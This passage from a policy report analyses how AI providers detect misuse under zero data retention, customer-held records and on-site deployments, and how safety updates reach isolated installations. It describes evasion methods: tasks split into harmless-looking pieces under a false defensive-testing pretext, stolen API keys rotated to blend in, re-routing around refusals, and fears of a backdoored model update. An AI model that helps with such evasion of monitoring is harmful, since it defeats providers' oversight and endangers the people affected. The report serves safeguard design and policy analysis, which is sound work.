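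The next version of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused about 0.05% of real traffic. Context helps even within a single conversation. Attackers had exploited classifiers that evaluated answers in isolation, so this version evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation.

Those figures cover a narrow set of dangerous topics and the attacks that testers thought to try. They probably overstate how well classifiers work in fields such as biology, where honest and dishonest users ask the same questions. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude for work on toxins that could have produced either medicines or weapons. Its classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and neither researcher was a novice or working on a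 known weapon.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow the useful work in such a field while blocking the harmful work, because the text does not reliably show the user's intent. The company wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users, much as custodians already restrict access to their records.

### Linking requests over time

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators split their attacks into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude they were doing defensive security testing. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

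*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared this group with other attackers by giving risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The espionage group scored 100. Yet it had used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores, and several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because it used an AI agent that carried out one stage of an attack after another and decided for itself what to do next. Software that only counted suspicious requests would have ranked the group among much less dangerous users.

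The study cannot show how many attackers Anthropic missed. It includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and from these Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to analyse.

Some misuse never produces a suspicious request. One user described in Anthropic's September report was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers in breach of European trade controls. The user asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are routine requests in purchasing. In another case, an app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps and passed them off as human to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation showed the deception.

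The clearest evidence of what a provider loses when it cannot read users' text comes from a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to the platform, which normally used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide its users' text. The investigators could learn how the platform worked because its developers also used Claude through accounts without ZDR.

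The classifier had blocked the request without any stored text, so it could still judge single requests. But the investigators would have had far less to follow up without the developers' other accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies that had ZDR.

Customer-held records should restore much of this ability within one customer's traffic, because the provider's software can reread earlier exchanges. How much they restore depends on how long the customer keeps them. A researcher planning work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and a political hacking campaign described in the same report lasted a month. Software that could reread only the last few days of messages would have processed only fragments of either. An attacker who learned how far back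 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) checks could spread the work over a longer period.

### Linking accounts across customers

A provider can often link accounts without reading the text. Anthropic has disrupted several campaigns of unauthorised distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers to train its own model. It attributes the largest to Alibaba. That campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic finds such networks partly from metadata, or information about the accounts and their traffic. In a separate case, it traced an account's logins to internet connections that a group of banned accounts had also used.

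This kind of detection should still work under both ZDR and customer-held records, since a provider still needs account details to run the service and send bills. The text of the requests adds evidence of what the accounts are doing. Alibaba's operators, for example, inserted the same instruction into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A repeated instruction can connect accounts that have nothing else in common, but only if the software can compare text from all of them.

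Metadata is less useful when attackers steal access from real customers. The political hacking campaign used only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The attacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Recognising the requests as a single campaign required comparing several customers' traffic.

EFS may make that comparison harder on some clouds. Pogorelec reports that for Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. If an attacker stole keys from one Amazon customer and one Google customer, each company would hold half of the evidence. They could connect it by sharing alerts, but neither they nor Anthropic appears to have announced an arrangement to do so.

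Software can find coordinated misuse without a person reading the conversations first. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that summarised conversations, removed private details and grouped similar summaries. By looking at these groups, Anthropic's staff found a network of accounts producing spam to influence search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio recovered the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy. That result is encouraging for research on how people use AI, but it does not measure how often Clio would find an attacker trying to hide. Clio also worked on conversations that Anthropic stored in one place, whereas customer-held records are spread across many separate accounts.

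### A thousand false alerts

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles one million interactions, ten of which are harmful, and its classifier detects 90% of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 1,000 false alerts and nine correct ones.

The classifier catches nine of the ten. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 interactions, which is about 1,000. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

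*(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%.*

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take one person about 84 hours. The next table keeps the number of true alerts at nine and varies the false-alarm rate. The rates of 0.38% and 0.05% match the refusal figures for Anthropic's two generations of classifiers, although a classifier that only raises alerts could use a different threshold.

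| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 9 | About 3,800 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8.3% |

A category and a severity would not be enough to tell the true alerts from the false ones here. Many of the false alerts would have the same category as the true ones, and the classifier has already flagged all of them as suspicious. Somebody has to read the text, or at least know what the user was trying to do.

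Linking alerts to accounts can reduce how much reviewers have to read. If all ten harmful interactions came from one intruder, the nine correct alerts would point to a single account, while the false alerts might be scattered over hundreds. Software could rank the intruder's account first before anyone opened a conversation. Better linking would also protect privacy, because reviewers would read fewer innocent people's conversations.

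False alerts can cluster on one account. At a rate of 0.1%, the hospital team's 40,000 discharge letters would produce 40 false alerts, all on the team's account, and the clinical detail in the letters could push the number much higher. The software might then rank an honest research project as more suspicious than a careful intruder. A hospital employee could clear the whole batch after reading a few letters and the project's application, but a provider that saw only the alerts' categories and severities could not.

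There are few figures on how often providers get such decisions wrong. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans between July and December 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly one for every 30 appeals. This ratio is not an error rate for its classifiers, because some people banned by mistake will not have appealed, Anthropic judged the appeals itself, and alerts that reviewers dismissed never led to bans. But the figures do show that some bans are mistaken, and that correcting them requires somebody who can examine what happened.

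### Who should read the alerts

Anthropic accepts that a human reviewer is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS, the customer's staff do this work.

For most of the hospital's alerts, that is an improvement, because hospital staff have permission to see patients' letters, know what the project is for, and can phone the researcher. Under EFS, an alert is what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that security teams can load these cases into the software they use to track other threats. The cases contain no prompts or responses, so a reviewer still has to find the exchange in the hospital's own records.

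The customer's reviewer cannot compare alerts across customers. If twenty customers received similar alerts on the same morning, a provider that saw all the alerts could recognise a campaign even without reading the text.

Some customers will also monitor poorly. UK Biobank missed the sale of its own data, and a custodian has less reason to monitor closely when misuse would probably harm strangers.

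A break-in creates a worse problem, because the intruder may see the alerts before the security team does. Anthropic describes an attack in which criminals used one stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud account in about three hours. If that account also held the company's monitoring records, the intruders could read the alerts about themselves and perhaps delete them. A customer can reduce this risk by having separate administrators control the records, as banks may already do.

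Customer review fails completely if the customer is the one misusing the model. The developers of the virologists' platform knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their users, so they built software that sent sensitive requests to a more permissive model. Sending alerts to customers like these would teach them what the provider's detector can catch. Anthropic also found that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the answers for training, and nobody at the shell company would have reported the alerts.

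Vetting should exclude many such customers. But the platform's users reached Claude through companies that had ZDR, so approving a company does not mean approving everyone it serves. A hospital that uses the model only for its own named researchers poses much less of this risk than a company that resells access.

The provider's staff would be better placed than the customer's staff to catch a dishonest customer, because they have no stake in protecting the customer and can compare it with others. However, they are less able to judge a discharge letter, and many custodians cannot lawfully show them one. For a research hospital, it is better to have its own staff read the text while the provider receives a signal for each alert and can suspend access. OpenAI has announced this arrangement, but Anthropic has not committed to it.

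A custodian that runs the model itself, even in an enclave, can neglect the alerts without anyone outside noticing, unless it agrees to let signals out.

### Evidence on the two commercial systems

By early December 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have published a test of how much misuse either Private Safety Processing or EFS detects. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's central claim, that its system finds patterns across interactions without staff reading them. OpenAI has published a technical white paper, but it is not an independent test.

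OpenAI and Anthropic also do not appear to have released their own figures for attacks caught, attacks missed or false alerts. Customers have some relevant experience. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among OpenAI's early testers, and Pogorelec quotes an engineer at Cisco who welcomed EFS for keeping data under the customer's control. Customers can tell whether the alerts they receive are useful, but they cannot count the attacks the software missed.

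The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers can measure how well misuse is detected, for instance by hiring outside experts to attack a system or paying people who find a way past its safeguards. Developers test safeguards both separately and together, because two safeguards that each work alone may still leave a gap when combined. For these systems, the most useful test would compare how well the same staged attacks are detected when the provider holds the records and when the customer does.

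Without such results, we have to infer the likely effects from the designs. A provider that runs the same software on the same text should detect misuse within one customer's traffic about equally well wherever the records are stored. Detection would suffer more when an attack spans several customers, or when only someone who can read the exchange and knows how attackers work could interpret an alert.

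Providers could also find it harder to improve their detectors. Guru and colleagues worked from summaries of what each of the 832 banned accounts had done, and Anthropic used their findings to update its classifiers. Pogorelec reports that under EFS, Anthropic will not train classifiers on customers' stored text. It can still learn from accounts without EFS, including ordinary consumers' accounts. But if an attacker tried a new method only against an EFS customer, Anthropic might not learn how it worked unless that customer chose to explain it.

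## How safety updates reach a sealed environment

When a provider learns of a new attack, it has to get a fix to every place where the model runs. If the provider hosts the model, it updates its own machines. In a secure data environment, somebody has to bring the fix in, and the rules that keep unknown software out also apply to safety updates.

### What a provider changes

After release, a provider may replace the model with a newly trained version, which can change any of its answers. The provider can also keep the same model and change only the classifiers, the rules on what they block, or one user's access.

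Some changes loosen the safeguards. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A hospital whose model refused to read letters about overdoses would want a similar change.

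The table shows how each change would normally arrive, assuming the provider runs the enclave and the hospital owns the on-site machines.

| Change | Hosted model | Enclave | Connected machine on site | Isolated machine on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Provider installs it | Provider installs it; hospital may have to accept a new fingerprint | Provider sends it over the link or sends a technician | Hospital staff carry it in, test it and install it |
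| New classifier | Provider installs it for all customers at once | As for a new model | Over the link | With the next delivery |
| New rule on what to block | Immediately | Immediately, unless the fingerprint covers the rules | Over the link | With the next delivery, unless the hospital can edit the rules |
| Suspended account | Provider blocks it | Provider blocks it, unless users are anonymous | Provider, if the machine needs its approval to run | Hospital only |

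### Providers' models on customers' sites

Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Google's Gemini models on their own premises. One version stays permanently connected to Google, and the other is air-gapped, so it can run without any outside connection. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singapore government agencies among the early users.

For the connected form, the customer buys a server that matches Google's exact specification, with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google Cloud's *How it works* explains that the model runs in enclaves, and that the machine must keep sending Google proof over the internet that nobody has tampered with them. If this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 minutes, the enclaves shut down until it resumes. Google presents the heartbeat as a security check, but presumably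 the company could also stop the model by refusing to renew its approval. An internet fault at the hospital lasting more than 30 minutes would stop the model too.

Later updates to the platform seem to need little from the customer, since SiliconANGLE (2025) lists "zero-touch updates" among the platform's features. It is less clear how often Gemini itself changes. In mid-2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) still listed only the first public preview, from September 2025. The notes show that some operating metrics go to Google's Cloud Monitoring service, but they do not specify whether Google receives anything about the content of prompts. In the preview, programs had to sign in through a shared software account because the system did not support individual users' identities, so a hospital would need its own record of which researcher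 sent each prompt.

The air-gapped form does not need a connection to Google, and the customer can manage it on its own premises, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Without a connection, Google receives no usage data automatically and cannot switch the model off remotely. On a related product, Google's air-gapped appliance, the customer's administrator authorises someone to run each upgrade. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes this procedure for the appliance's software and firmware, but does not cover new versions of Gemini.

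A lawsuit has made more information public about Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for US national security agencies. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. Much of what follows comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut.

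Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a contractor and has no further role in the deployment. It cannot see the prompts, alter the installed model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore has no technical way to enforce its two bans.

Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, and the department and outside cloud companies test the new model before anyone may use it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

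OpenAI chose a different arrangement for the same department. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates the safeguards and updates the classifiers. OpenAI employees with security clearance help the government and stay "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI published this description the day after reaching the agreement, so the description is not evidence of how quickly a fix reaches a classified network in practice.

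Using cleared employees could suit secure data environments, which already accredit outsiders. A hospital could accredit a few of the provider's engineers to examine flagged letters and adjust the safeguards inside the environment, so that no text has to leave it.

| Installation | Who installs updates | What the provider learns about use | Whether the provider can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
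| Gemini, connected | Google installs the first version; platform updates are automatic | Whether the machine passes attestation; some operating metrics | Probably, through the heartbeat |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Customer's staff, if Google follows the same procedure as for its appliance | Nothing automatically, if there is no connection | Not remotely |
| Claude Gov | Department or its contractors, after testing | No prompts or risk scores | No |
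| OpenAI, classified cloud | OpenAI, for the safeguards | Enough to check its red lines, according to OpenAI | It can terminate the contract |

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that three national laboratories share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had promised "o1 or another o-series model", which allowed for a newer model by the time of installation. Los Alamos did not announce who would install later versions, what OpenAI would learn about how the model was used, or whether OpenAI could withdraw it.

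### Trusting whoever sends the updates

An update channel lets an outside company change software inside the environment, so the custodian has to trust that company even if the company can never see the data. This became the central issue in the dispute over Claude Gov.

The department first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach an installed model, the government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, and noted that many defence suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. The department had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases in a new version.

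A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic under a different law. In response to the point that Anthropic had no "kill switch", the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive.

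The dissenting judge thought the law covered only subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also criticises the ruling, though CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

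The courts disagreed about the law, but both accepted that a supplier with no access to an installed product can still change how the next version behaves. A hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because testing a new version on sample letters would probably miss a hidden function that responds only to a rare phrase. Isolation would at least stop that function from sending the letters out.

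Updates made in good faith can also weaken oversight. Release notes from Google Cloud (2024) for its air-gapped platform describe a fault in which monitoring data filled a disk and made the monitoring software crash repeatedly. Google fixed it by cutting the default retention period for those metrics to 24 hours. The fix was reasonable, but a custodian who needed the previous week's metrics to investigate an incident would have lost them unless someone had read the notes and changed the setting.

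### A new fingerprint for every change

Any change to the measured code changes its fingerprint, so attestation makes secret updates harder but also slows legitimate ones. Before the hospital's computers accept a new version, somebody has to read the changed code, build the program from it and confirm the fingerprints match. The hospital then adds the new fingerprint to its list of accepted versions. It should also remove the old one, or the operator could keep running the version with the weakness and still pass the check.

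A thorough inspection takes far too long when a fix is urgent. A custodian could not repeat audits like those of Meta's and Google's systems for every new classifier, so reviewers would have to focus on what had changed since the last full audit. Hospitals could share the cost of a single reviewer, but they would then all depend on that reviewer's speed and judgement.

A provider can avoid some of the delay by keeping its blocking rules in a separate file that the fingerprint does not cover. It could then add a newly discovered attack to the file within minutes. However, the hospital could not use attestation to check the contents of that file. Auditors found this kind of gap in Meta's system. If the rules can only block an answer, a bad rule would at worst interrupt the research. But if they can also control where the software sends a flagged letter, the hospital needs to approve every change.

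In Google's connected system, Google verifies the customer's machine. Google Cloud does not describe the customer inspecting or approving a new version before it is installed. The heartbeat protects Google's weights and software from the customer, but the hospital would still have to rely on Google's word about what an update contains.

### Slow approval and urgent fixes

Secure data environments admit software slowly because their staff have to check that a new tool cannot leak records, and they usually have many projects to look after. Attackers move faster. The virologists' platform, for example, got round Anthropic's ban within days.

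Ordinary security patches have a similar delay. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped appliance 1.0.4 release notes* (2026) are dated March 27, and the release includes an operating system image labelled 20260117. If the label is a date, the image was nearly ten weeks old by the time customers could install it. In the 2024 release for the larger air-gapped platform, the equivalent gap was 25 days. Customers also had to upgrade every machine in the installation with each release to get the security fixes.

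Custodians accept such delays partly because a machine with no outside connection is hard to attack through a software flaw. Isolation protects less against a flaw in the model's safeguards, which anyone with a login can exploit by typing a prompt. A safety update is also harder to test than a typical security patch, which fixes a known flaw. A new classifier changes which texts the system blocks, and the hospital has to try it on some discharge letters to find out how it treats them.

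Researchers also have reason to resist updates, because an update can change their results. If a new model version reads the same 40,000 letters and counts a different number of patients without follow-up plans, nobody can immediately tell whether the first count was wrong or the new model interprets the letters differently. Replacing only the classifier keeps the model's answers the same, but it can still bias the team's estimate. If the hospital installed a stricter classifier halfway through the job and it began to block letters about overdoses, the second half of the table would be missing a group of patients who may be especially likely to need follow-up.

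If the job takes hours or days, the hospital can avoid this conflict by holding back updates until the run finishes. The conflict returns when a journal reviewer asks the team to repeat the analysis a year later. With a local model, the custodian can store the old weights and load them only to rerun the team's approved program, without letting anyone type new prompts. If the model is hosted, the provider may have retired the old version by then. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in under six months, so a project that waits months for approval may begin with a different version from the one named in its application.

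### Withdrawing a model or leaving it alone

A provider can withdraw a hosted model in minutes. It can probably stop a connected model remotely through the connection. If a model's weights are encrypted in an enclave, the provider can withhold the decryption key the next time the enclave starts. But if the provider has installed a model on an isolated machine without a key like this, ending the contract removes the customer's right to use the model, and the copy keeps working until the customer deletes it.

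Nobody can recall open weights that people have downloaded. The developer can take down the file and publish a warning, but existing copies still run, and the developer may not know who has them. A hospital that uses an open-weight model therefore has to watch for warnings itself. It can delete its copy, or stop its researchers from using it, without asking anyone.

Removing a model can be slow even when the customer wants it gone. The Department of War gave its offices up to 180 days to take Anthropic's products out of their systems, although it had just called the products a national security risk. Contractors had built Claude into products and services that the department used. A hospital could stop using a model the same afternoon if it used it for only one table, but it would need a plan for replacing the model if it had built it into dozens of projects.

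Some custodians may reasonably decide not to update a model. A public service needs constant updates partly because huge numbers of people try to get past its safeguards. An isolated model with thirty accredited users faces far fewer attempts and, without an internet connection, cannot attack anyone online. Every update could also introduce a fault, so a version that staff have tested thoroughly on their own letters may be safer than a newer one they have barely examined.

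This argument is strongest for a modest open-weight model that does one narrow job and that its users could download anyway. It is much weaker for a closed frontier model, particularly one that refuses fewer requests. An intruder with a stolen login could try every jailbreak published since the model was installed, and the frozen model would have no added protection against them.
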